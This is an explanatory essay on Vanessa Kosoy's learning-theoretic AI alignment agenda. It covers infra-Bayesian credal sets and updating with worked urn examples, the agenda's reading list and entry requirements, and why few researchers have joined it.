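# Bringing new researchers into mathematical alignment agendas built by one person

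## Mathematical alignment programmes built by one person

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a standard statement of the problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend. An agent, in this literature, is roughly a system that has goals, learns models of the world and uses those models to plan. Most researchers approach the problem through experiments on existing AI models, in which they train a model, look for unwanted behaviour and adjust the training. A much smaller number work on the mathematics of agents in general, and a few of their programmes were each designed largely by one person.

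The main example is the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) of Vanessa Kosoy, a former software engineer who wants a mathematical theory of agents that can be used to prove that an AI design is aligned. Kosoy has published the agenda, taught it and advertised paid work on it, but very few people have joined, and it is not obvious why.

### Why start from theory

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a long status report on the programme, Kosoy first argues that a theory of agents would let researchers build a model in which a particular AI design provably is or is not aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture with strong support, as cryptographers do. The remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions, which people could then examine one by one. Kosoy compares this to a provably secure protocol, which does not protect a user whose password is a birthday.

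She also distrusts extrapolation. A trend in today's systems may break at a larger scale or under a different algorithm, and without a theory nobody can predict the break. In an interview with Will Petillo, she contrasted AI research with climate science. Physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they argue about how many degrees to expect, whereas AI researchers, on her account, have something more like two curves that happen to rise together. She grants that trial and error will probably fix the faults of present models well enough, but she objects that the method stops working once a single failure is a global catastrophe.

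Parts of this argument are older than the LTA or have support outside it. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, already held that building aligned systems requires theory beyond what is needed to build misaligned ones. The *Learning Theory* research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats many alignment failures as failures of learning, as when a model does well on its training objective and then acts unsafely in a new setting.

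The agenda's weak point is its connection to the AI that companies build. Nearly all of that AI uses deep learning, which is not the agenda's focus and which, as Kosoy acknowledges, nobody has a good mathematical theory of. She told Petillo of three ways the work could still matter. Someone may develop a theory of deep learning that fits together with her theory of agents. The agenda may produce new algorithms of its own. Or engineers may design practical systems by analogy with toy ones they understand, as the designers of deep Q-learning did with the simpler Q-learning. All of these take time, and even those most sympathetic to theory disagree about how much is left. MIRI moved to outreach and policy because its staff concluded that too little remained, whereas Kosoy, when Petillo asked, expected multiple decades before AI became an existential risk.

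### What makes an agenda single-architect

A single-architect agenda is a research programme whose goals, definitions and main results come largely from one person. Three questions help to identify one: who sets the definitions, who proves the main results, and who can judge whether a new contribution advances the programme.

The LTA is clearly one person's programme in its definitions. Kosoy described it to Petillo as "the program I created", and she decides what counts as one of its problems. The results are less clearly one person's work. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed the theory called infra-Bayesianism with her, and Kosoy's page on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, credits Appel as first author of a later paper on robust decision-making. The judging test is the hardest to apply from outside. A specialist in learning theory can check whether a proof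 is correct, but the person to ask whether the agenda needed the theorem is still mostly Kosoy.

Unlike a programme built by one person, agent foundations, the wider search for a mathematical account of what agents are, has several independent leaders. It includes the LTA, MIRI's proof-based models and Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, names eight people under agent foundations, and each can redefine a problem without the others' permission. Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, is a smaller example. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, lists two Timaeus leaders, Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, as joint mentors, and a newcomer can learn the underlying mathematics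 from a textbook by Watanabe.

A team inside a laboratory or a government institute also differs because its employer owns the research plan, pays the salaries, and can hire a replacement when someone leaves. One example is AISI's work on asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method would succeed given unlimited resources), which the *Shallow review* estimates has five to ten full-time researchers.

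Kosoy's position is unusual but not unique. The same survey lists only Steve Byrnes for an agenda on the brain circuitry behind human social instincts, and only Abram Demski for research on how agents could modify themselves while keeping their goals. Few researchers work on theory in general. The survey estimates that several lines of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained models, have 30 to 60 full-time people each, while none of its estimates for theoretical work on agents and their guarantees is above ten.

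### The learning-theoretic agenda

The goal of the LTA is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, one that covers humans as well as machines. Its starting point is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI takes every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives more weight to shorter programs, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Some of the programs never halt, and no procedure can tell in general which ones. Kosoy uses the defects of AIXI as a work plan, and her 2023 report sorts them into five problems:

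1. Real agents have limited computing power. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal universal prior", a weighting of hypotheses that favours simple ones, is rich enough for the real world and still allows efficient learning and planning.
2. AIXI does well on average across an ensemble of possible worlds, which promises little about any particular one. The agenda seeks regret bounds, proved limits on how much worse a learning agent does than one that knew the right hypothesis from the start.
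3. AIXI's goals refer only to its own observations. People care about things they never observe directly, such as how many others suffer from malaria, and the theory needs a way to express such goals.
4. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by how easily it describes the agent's own inputs and outputs. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields instead, and infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later part of the agenda, is an attempt to build agents that reason about the universe in that way.
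5. AIXI is ideal and real agents are not. A descriptive theory would take any system and measure how far it behaves like an agent, and in pursuit of what.

The second problem is hard partly because some actions can't be undone. Suppose that in one possible world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that in another world the two are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in gets one guess and no chance to learn from it, so no useful regret bound can cover both worlds. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps. One of her proposals for dealing with them is the metacognitive agent, which can run programs and study their outputs, and so learns about computations as well as its surroundings. Another strand of the research concerns how learning agents behave when they interact.

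Physicalist Superimitation, at the applied end of Kosoy's agenda, is an informal design for an AI that would find its user among the computations the universe is running, infer what that user values, and act on it. Kosoy thinks the argument for building a theory of agents is much more robust than the argument for this particular protocol, and she expects the theory to help analyze rival protocols too. Doubting the protocol is therefore not enough reason to drop the rest of the agenda.

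### The problem of realizability

Kosoy complains that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda. It addresses one difficulty within the second problem, the failure of realizability, which is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) made this assumption, and that it is false for an agent in the real world. An agent can only work with hypotheses that it has the resources to compute, and the world is more complex than any of those, in large part because it contains other agents and the agent itself. Perfect self-prediction also leads to paradox, since an agent that hears a forecast of its next action can do the opposite.

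The theorems that guarantee a Bayesian reasoner accurate predictions in the long run do not apply when the truth lies outside its hypotheses. Kosoy gives the example of a world that consists of an endless string of bits, in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over the whole string, so it has to assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, and those will be wrong. Averaging many such distributions does not help, because the average is also a single distribution.

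An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state only that the even-numbered bits of a sequence are zero. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions that agree with this statement (a closed, convex set, or credal set), and the agent plans for the worst case within the set. The agent can then learn and exploit that regularity without assuming anything about the other bits. Such sets were already familiar in decision theory and mathematical economics as imprecise probability. Kosoy says the new parts are the link to reinforcement learning and some generalisations that she and Appel added.

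It is debatable how much this difficulty matters in practice. Vinayak Pathak accepts that realizability is an extremely unrealistic assumption and that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but is unsure when learning requires an exact simulation. The 2023 report describes two candidate solutions besides infra-Bayesianism. One uses the hypothesis nearest to the truth, with a loss that grows with the distance between them. Kosoy favours infra-Bayesianism because it also handles environments that predict what the agent will do, and because it led to infra-Bayesian physicalism. She does not see how to get either from the alternatives.

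### People and institutions

Kosoy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for more than 15 years, mostly on computer vision algorithms. She began alignment research in her free time around 2016. MIRI later paid for some of it, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let her do it full time. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a 2016 paper she wrote with Appel, so their collaboration began before the agenda essay. Most of the later dates below come from Kosoy's own list of posts.

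| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Kosoy and Appel write *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* |
| 2018 | Kosoy publishes the essay that sets out the agenda |
| 2020 | Kosoy and Appel publish the sequence of posts that introduces infra-Bayesianism |
| November 2021 | Kosoy posts infra-Bayesian physicalism, with two further posts of proofs |
| March to September 2022 | Openings appear for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism and for a mathematician; a prize follows |
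| April 2023 | Kosoy publishes the status report |
| October and November 2023 | Kosoy advertises a MATS track and posts the reading list |
| May and October 2024 | A paper on infra-Bayesian bandits appears, then recorded lectures |
| February 2025 | Kosoy gauges interest in a mentorship programme of her own |
| April and June 2025 | Two papers appear, one with Appel as first author and one by Kosoy alone |
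| January 2026 | Kosoy seeks applicants through PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines |

Kosoy is director of AI research at ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli non-profit. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page also lists her as a member of ALTER's executive board. (A fundraising project for learning-theoretic researchers uses the same acronym, which its donation page spells out as Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources.) She also leads a research group called CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. She is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, the Israeli technical university, and says that her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER. Academic learning theorists, who have no prior stake in the agenda, therefore see at least some of it.

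### Many open problems and very few people

Software engineers use the term bus factor, or truck factor, for the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. In an undated grant request for CORAL, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists the team as herself and Appel and asks for money to hire a third researcher. The *Shallow review* estimates three full-time people and also names Gergely Szücs, who has used infra-Bayesian physicalism to work on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. With a core of two or three people, the LTA can have a bus factor no higher than that, and it may be one if the judging test above is right.

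According to Kosoy, her learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) has room for many more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that extra people on the same programme add little. Kosoy replied in the 2023 report that the LTA is an exception because it has "shovel-ready" problems that people can attack in parallel. The report lists 18 research directions, half of them split into smaller projects, and some come with explicit conjectures to prove or refute. She said she would put considerable effort into bringing researchers in. Nearly two years later, Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* again wrote that the agenda needs more researchers. She hoped to accept two to four participants and described interest so far as modest.

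A headcount misses some of the activity. Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, have written on infra-Bayesianism, and several MATS scholars have completed projects. Academics outside the programme have also worked on some of the same problems. In later notes to the 2023 report, Kosoy records that Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on one of her directions, and that a model she proposed for another already existed in the literature under a different name. However, the judgement that the problems are ready is Kosoy's own, and they may look less ready to someone who has to learn the definitions first.

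Kosoy's own explanation, in the interview with Petillo, is a shortage of theorists. If she is right, training and paid positions should bring people in. The theory may instead be badly explained, as she partly concedes when she writes that the mostly technical output leaves people confused about its purpose. In that case, better guides and lectures should help. Or capable people may have understood the agenda well enough and decided that it isn't worth the effort, which neither salaries nor clearer writing would do much to change.

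## What a newcomer has to learn

All three explanations depend partly on how much a person must learn before the agenda's open problems make sense. If most of the difficulty comes from the mathematics, better writing can remove only some of it, and people who have already learned the mathematics for other reasons could join soonest.

### The reading list

Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* because more and more people were asking for one. She had held it back out of perfectionism, since she had not read every entry in full and suspected that better sources existed for some topics. She now keeps it more or less up to date and uses it with the MATS scholars she mentors. The list contains 15 books, not counting alternatives and bonus items. Kosoy singles out particular chapters or parts in 12 of them, so a newcomer has much less to read.

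The general mathematics consists of probability, functional analysis, game theory, category theory and a little information theory. Probability at the level of Durrett's graduate textbook lets a theorist reason about an agent that never stops observing. Functional analysis extends linear algebra to spaces of functions. The agenda uses it because one can treat a probability distribution as a rule that turns any payoff function into an expected payoff, and an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a looser rule of this kind. Game theory is needed because planning for the worst case amounts to playing against an opponent who picks it. Category theory, the study of how mathematical structures compose, helps build complicated agents and environments from parts.

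Kosoy also lists three books on theoretical computer science. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory they take, so it is directly relevant to agents with limited computing power. The lambda calculus is a minimal programming language, which suits a theory whose hypotheses are often programs. Automata are simple abstract machines that provide examples of environments an agent can provably learn in reasonable time.

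Newcomers get the idea of a proved guarantee from learning theory. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explains how many examples a learner needs before its predictions become reliable. Lattimore and Szepesvári cover bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. Bandits are about the simplest setting for proving a regret bound, because the agent's choices don't change its later options. Hutter's book on AIXI is also part of this background.

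In reinforcement learning proper, an agent's actions affect what happens next, which makes the proofs harder. On this topic, Kosoy lists a recorded introduction and six research papers from 2005 to 2023. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer bound the regret of an agent that sees the full state of its world. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour study an agent that sees only part of the state and cannot start over.

The agent foundations layer has only two texts, one by Yudkowsky and Soares on decision theory and one by Demski and Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Both are useful mainly for explaining the purpose of the formal work. The agenda's own writings come next and cover infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, what Kosoy calls formal computational realism, and metacognitive agents.

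The conversion into university courses assumes that the reader has finished the first two years of a mathematics degree, studies mainly the chapters Kosoy singles out, and does exercises. It also assumes that a one-semester course takes about 150 hours of work. The table includes general topology because MATS lists it as required background for Kosoy's stream.

| Layer | Subjects | Courses |
|---|---|---|
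| General mathematics | Topology, functional analysis, probability (1 each); category theory (½); information and game theory (½ together) | 4 |
| Theoretical computer science | Complexity (1); lambda calculus and automata (½) | 1½ |
| Learning theory | Statistical learning (1); bandits and online learning (1); AIXI (½) | 2½ |
| Reinforcement learning theory | Markov decision processes (½); lectures and papers (1) | 1½ |
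| Agent foundations and the agenda | Two introductory texts; posts, papers and lectures on the agenda | 1½ |

The total is about 11 courses, or 1,650 hours, which is roughly 40 weeks of full-time study. The last row is the least certain guess, because research papers do not come with a course's pacing or exercises. Few people would start from zero. A mathematician who already knows topology, functional analysis and probability has about eight courses left, and a learning theorist who has covered complexity, probability, game theory, bandits and reinforcement learning has about five. Nobody needs all of it for a first project either. For example, someone proving a bound for bandits does not need category theory.

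### What applicants must already be able to do

The entry requirements are narrower than the reading list. MATS lists four fields as necessary for the stream: theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. Most of the other topics on the list, including statistical learning theory, game theory and category theory, are a bonus. Kosoy also treated familiarity with the reading list as a bonus in her 2025 call for a mentorship programme, and she set the same conditions for PIBBSS applicants in 2026.

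In those two calls, Kosoy requires experience in mathematical research, including proving non-trivial original theorems. For MATS, the theorems must be difficult. Applicants for the MATS stream should also have practice in turning vague problem descriptions into rigorous ones, and in identifying gaps in their own knowledge and filling them from the literature. Kosoy does not ask for a degree, but she describes the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc and says a strong applicant would have at least one publication, preprint or comparable work. For the 2025 programme, she also planned to send every applicant a test with several mathematical problems.

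Courses do not teach most of this. Undergraduates prove theorems that their lecturers already know to be true, and people usually learn to find and prove new ones during a doctorate. The demand for rigour fits the work Kosoy offers, because in a typical project the participant takes an idea that exists only in outline and writes a fuller or more exact account of it, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. Many people could therefore read the whole list and still be far from meeting the standard.

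Infra-Bayesianism contains a good example of turning a vague requirement into a rigorous one. The vague requirement is that new information should not make an agent abandon a good plan that already allowed for that information. This is nearly automatic with ordinary probabilities but fails with credal sets, as an example with a small urn shows.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

Suppose an agent knows that at most 25 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, but has no view on how likely each possible number of red balls is. An ordinary Bayesian still has to choose one probability of drawing red. An agent with a credal set keeps every distribution in which that probability lies between 0 and 1/4. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for ignorance that a person cannot reduce to a single probability.

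The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. If 10% and 20% are both possible and nothing favours either, then a mixture such as 15% should be possible too. The set is also closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, so a worst member exists. The term "credal set" comes from Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains.

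For each action, the agent calculates the expected payoff under every distribution in the set and notes the lowest. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is guaranteed to be at least that value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, which gives it a justification beyond caution.

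### An urn that makes an agent change its mind

A second urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent is told only that it is not yellow and must bet on red or black, receiving 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. The set-up adapts a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, and *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) works through a version with different colours.

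Write *b* for the probability that the ball is black. It can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is then 2/3 − *b*. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

- Bet on black if the ball is not yellow. The agent wins on yellow and on black, with probability (2/3 − *b*) + *b* = 2/3, whatever *b* is.
- Bet on red if the ball is not yellow. The agent wins on yellow and on red, with probability (2/3 − *b*) + 1/3 = 1 − *b*. In the worst case, with no yellow balls at all, this is 1/3.

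By the worst-case rule the agent plans to bet on black.

The agent is now told that the ball is not yellow. The natural way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, which means deleting yellow and dividing by the probability of what remains, 1/3 + *b*. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*), which is at least 1/3. The chance of black becomes *b*/(1/3 + *b*), which can be as low as 0 because the urn may contain no black balls. The agent therefore switches to betting on red, which now has the better worst case.

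| Black balls in the urn | Red wins, after separate updating | Black wins, after separate updating | Whole plan with red | Whole plan with black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The plan covered exactly this message, so nothing unexpected has happened. But an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so while planning, the agent could offset its poor prospects on black with its good prospects on yellow. Separate updating drops yellow from the calculation, which makes the urn without black balls look disastrous.

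### How to keep the plan

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to throw away less. For each value of *b*, the agent keeps the original weights of red and black, 1/3 and *b*, without dividing them by anything. Such weights form an unnormalised measure, one that need not add up to 1. The agent also keeps one extra number, the payoff it expected from the branch that the message ruled out. Here that is 2/3 − *b*, the chance of yellow times the payoff of 1. To value a bet, it adds the weight of the winning colour to the extra number:

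- Red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*) = 1 − *b*, which is 1/3 at worst.
- Black is worth *b* + (2/3 − *b*) = 2/3 in every case.

These are the same figures as in the original plan, so the agent still bets on black. Without the extra number, red would be worth 1/3 and black *b*, which can be 0, so the agent would switch again.

Appel and Kosoy call such a pair, a measure and a non-negative number, an a-measure. In general the agent finishes the update by subtracting the same amount from all the extra numbers and rescaling all the pairs by one common factor, so that a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1 and a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0. In the urn example this step changes nothing, because those values are already right. The factor must be common because the total weight 1/3 + *b* shows how strongly each possible urn predicted the message, and dividing every distribution by its own total would erase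 that information.

Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* motivates the construction with a coin example. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two reward schemes applies. Its best plan is to say "tails" regardless, which guarantees 1/2, while saying whatever the coin shows guarantees only 1/4. But if the agent sees heads and updates the hypothesis for each scheme separately, the two answers look equally good.

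An agent that updates in this way holds beliefs that depend on its payoffs, which takes some getting used to. If the urn game is changed so that yellow pays nothing, then before the message red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on red, and it should still do so after the message. It hears the same message and faces the same two bets as in the original game, but the right bet is different. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) concludes from a similar urn that any method that considers only the remaining part of the decision must give the same answer in both games, so it has to break one of the two plans.

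### What economists had already worked out

Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), 27 years before the infra-Bayesian posts. Pires summarizes it in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). The agent picks an outcome, then compares two options as if both would have led to that outcome had the observed event not happened. If that outcome is the best available, the agent in effect keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

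The urn example confirms this. A payoff of 1 on yellow is the best prize, and "not yellow" is most probable when the urn has 60 black balls and no yellow ones. Black then wins with probability 2/3 and red with probability 1/3, the same values that the a-measures gave. But the payoff the agent assumes for yellow has to match what the game pays. If the agent assumes the best prize when yellow pays nothing, it will plan to bet on red and then bet on black, which Hanany and Klibanoff count as a failure of the maximum-likelihood version of the rule.

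Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs through preferences between options and did not use a-measures. An economist who works on ambiguity may therefore find the update rule familiar and the regret bounds new, while a learning theorist is likely to find the opposite.

Economists have proposed other ways out. Epstein and Schneider enlarge the credal set until separate updating becomes consistent. The enlarged set combines every possible chance of "not yellow" with every possible chance of red given "not yellow". In the urn above, it would include a distribution in which all 90 balls are red, although the agent knows that exactly 30 are. Betting on black would then guarantee 0 from the start, so the agent would plan to bet on red and stick to it, giving up a sure 2/3. Epstein and Schneider accept that their method has this kind of drawback for Ellsberg's urn, and recommend it for settings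 such as finance, where they see no such conflict. Hanany and Klibanoff instead apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, which they select based on the plan and the available options. In one variant of their urn, the sets that preserve the two plans share no distribution.

Pires defends separate updating. She argues that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution unless it is sure the distribution is wrong. She also assumes that preferences after an event should not depend on what the agent would have received had the event not occurred. Many people share that intuition, but an agent that follows it will sometimes break its plans. The LTA favors keeping the plan, which makes sense because it is meant to prove regret bounds. A regret bound applies to a whole policy, which gives instructions for every possible history, so an agent that drops its policy halfway loses the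 guarantee.

### From three colours to endless histories

The urn example requires only fractions because it has three outcomes and one decision. The agents in the LTA act and observe forever, and their hypotheses are about infinite histories. Even if each observation is one bit, there are uncountably many histories, and a distribution may give every one of them probability zero. The theorist therefore has to assign probabilities to sets of histories, which requires measure theory.

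A newcomer needs topology to understand when two hypotheses are close. One common measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two distributions agree for the first billion steps and then predict completely different things, their total variation distance is as large as it can be, although the difference would matter little to an agent that cares less about the distant future. Appel and Kosoy use the weak topology, in which distributions converge if the expected value of every bounded continuous payoff function converges. This suits an agent that cannot describe its world exactly, because its hypotheses can count as approaching the truth if they stay accurate for longer and longer.

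A theorist also needs to know that a best policy exists. An infinite set of policies might not have one, just as there is no largest number below 1. The usual proof shows that the worst-case payoff varies continuously with the policy and that the set of policies is compact, which roughly means that any infinite sequence of policies keeps returning arbitrarily close to some policy in the set. Together, these facts guarantee a best policy.

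The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* contains a typical step, which shows that when a sequence of policies converges to a limit, the distributions over histories converge too, and so do the credal sets that contain them. For any time *T*, policies far enough along the sequence make the same choices as the limit up to *T*. The distance between two histories that agree up to *T* is at most γ to the power *T*, where γ is below 1, so a large enough *T* makes this distance arbitrarily small. The argument takes a few lines, but the reader has to know the weak topology, a metric that produces it, and a way to measure the distance between two sets.

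A newcomer needs functional analysis once the extra numbers from the urn appear. A set of a-measures assigns a worst-case value to every payoff function, and two different sets may assign the same values. Appel and Kosoy want each belief to have one standard form, so they add to the set every pair that leaves these values unchanged. Some of these pairs contain negative weights, which the extra number must be large enough to offset. They compare the negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. A duality theorem then lets the theorist work with the function that gives the worst-case values instead of the set, which shortens some long proofs to a couple of lines.

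None of this shows that an agent can learn a good policy from experience. Proving that requires regret bounds, which in the infra-Bayesian version compare worst-case guarantees. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes the regret vanish for every hypothesis in the class as the agent becomes more patient. Traps and slow learning are both obstacles, and because learning can be slow, theorists also want to know how fast regret shrinks. If total regret over *n* rounds grows like the square root of *n*, the average regret per round falls towards zero, and after 10,000 rounds it is on the order of a hundredth of a unit.

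In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proves bounds of this kind in one of the simplest settings. Each arm has its own fixed credal set, which the agent does not know. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. Kosoy measures regret against the value of this game, gives an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret, and proves lower bounds for some special cases. The setting is easy to confuse with related ones such as smoothed online learning. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, the learner in smoothed online learning knows the credal set in advance, whereas in a robust bandit it has to learn the set.

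Papers on full reinforcement learning are denser. One definition in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) starts from a recommended action for each step and state, a function *f* that scores the possible next states, and a constant *c*. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions for which the expected value of *f* plus the reward is at least *c*. This means the agent believes that if it takes the recommended action, its reward and next state will together be worth at least *c* on average, and it believes nothing about the other actions. A newcomer who can work out what such a definition means is probably ready to read the paper. Most people would need much of the learning theory layer first.

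### How far a reader can get without the machinery

Understanding the motivation for infra-Bayesianism requires only school mathematics. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, by Brittany Gelb, describes a Bayesian who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and estimates it from the flips so far. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long run, the Bayesian assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but that side never appears in the next run, which is twice as long. Realizability fails here, and more data never corrects the error.

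Gelb's other main example shows the benefit of the worst-case rule. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and a player may bet on the answer, winning 1.10 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with his answers, expects to gain 0.05. But Omega can pick a question Bob will get wrong. Bob then wins only if he would be right on both, which has probability 1/4, so he loses an average of 0.475 per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes the possibility that Omega chooses this way. Her worst case is negative for every bet and 0 for refusing, so she refuses.

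A reader who has taken one undergraduate course in complexity theory can also follow the dispute over realizability. Pathak illustrated the doubt with a hidden function that labels graphs either by the size of their largest clique (a group of points all connected to each other) or by the size of their largest independent set (a group with no connections). Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but a learner that may choose its own test graph can submit one with every possible connection and see immediately which function it faces. Learning can therefore be easy even when no efficient learner could simulate the hypotheses. The reply is that such cases are rare and contrived, and that a class broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe is very unlikely to be one of them.

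A reader can go further by working through finite cases, which involve calculations like the urn's. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents that plan with a-measures in a finite setting, where each belief has a probabilistic part and an offset. A programmer can experiment with such agents without knowing any topology.

Updating in general is harder to reach. In Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the third and fourth parts stay with credal sets, and only the fifth goes beyond them. Yet the urn example needs more than credal sets after a single message, because the agent's new belief consists of weights and extra numbers. Appel and Kosoy warned readers of their original posts that the concepts build on one another and that nobody could absorb them in one sitting. They now recommend Gelb's sequence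 as the introduction instead. Even a reader who finishes it may be unable to tell whether a proposed class of hypotheses is learnable, or whether a given bound can be improved. The agenda's open problems involve questions like these, and answering them takes the research experience that Kosoy asks of applicants.

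## The view that the agenda lacks trained researchers

Kosoy argues that the LTA needs more mathematicians. In her view, alignment needs a mathematical theory, the LTA is the best attempt at one, and it has many problems that different people could work on at once but too few people able to solve them. She made this argument in her 2025 call for a mentorship programme and repeated it almost word for word for PIBBSS applicants in January 2026.

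### Why theory, and why this theory

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy starts from an asymmetry between capability and alignment, which she credits to Soares. Enough brute-force search for successful behaviour will produce capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain. But such a search has no similar tendency to find human values, which are a tiny and accidental part of the space of possible values. Trial and error could therefore produce very capable agents long before anyone knows how to align them.

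Building a harmless AI doesn't solve this problem, because somebody else can still build a dangerous one. Kosoy thinks safety requires AI strong enough to defend against the dangerous kind, and that this defensive AI would need superhuman models of the world and long-term plans. It would act in situations far from anything in its training data, so its builders would need some reason to expect its good behaviour to carry over. Regulation can't give them that reason. Kosoy thinks it only provides more time, and that working on theory is the best use of that time.

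This seems a good argument for understanding how AI systems generalise, but it is a weaker one for a theory of agents in general, since someone could accept all of it and study deep learning instead. Kosoy answers that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to superhuman AI, and that she wants the theory to describe humans too, because an AI might have to learn its values from them. The agenda starts from learning theory because she regards learning as the core of thinking, a view she believes recent progress in AI strongly supports.

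Both calls describe the LTA as "our last best chance" for solving the technical side of alignment. Kosoy finds some other agendas useful, but mostly to the extent that people can combine them with hers. That is a very strong claim, but mathematicians don't have to accept it to join. They only have to think that the agenda is a better use of the next few years than the alternatives. The time available matters more. Training people who need a year of study before they can contribute makes sense if dangerous AI is decades away, as Kosoy told Petillo, but most of them would arrive too late if it is only a few years away.

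### What a newcomer would work on

The 2025 call at first had no list of projects. Pathak asked for one because applying took a fair amount of time, and Kosoy added nine examples. One is about when agents can learn decision rules based on credal sets. Two are about selection theorems, which are roughly results showing that any system that performs well enough must have certain agent-like features. Another is about the bridge transform, the operation used in infra-Bayesian physicalism to determine which computations the universe is running. Another is about string diagrams, a graphical notation from category theory, for credal sets.

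These topics are different enough that someone could work on selection theorems and ignore string diagrams, which supports Kosoy's claim that people can work in parallel. In the grant request for CORAL, Kosoy names three main areas: metacognitive agents, settings with several agents, and compositional learning theory, which studies how a learner can exploit the way complicated things are built from simpler parts. The core group is two or three people, so most of the 18 directions in the 2023 report probably have nobody working on them full time.

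The projects are modest, though, since most are write-ups of existing ideas. The planned programme lasted three months, or about 520 hours of full-time work, and a learning theorist with five courses left on the reading list would need about 750 hours to finish them. Few people could do much more than a write-up in three months.

Writing up an idea can advance the theory, because an idea that sounds fine in outline may turn out to be false or ill-defined once someone states it exactly. If the idea survives, the result is mostly a better account of something Kosoy already had in mind. Her *Offer of co-authorship* was even more clearly about exposition. A statistics journal had rejected her paper on forecasting with incomplete models but allowed her to resubmit it, and the reviewers mainly wanted more citations and more discussion of related work. Kosoy offered co-authorship to anyone who would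 do most of the revision and make the paper more accessible. Someone who has never proved a hard theorem could do that job if they know the literature and write well.

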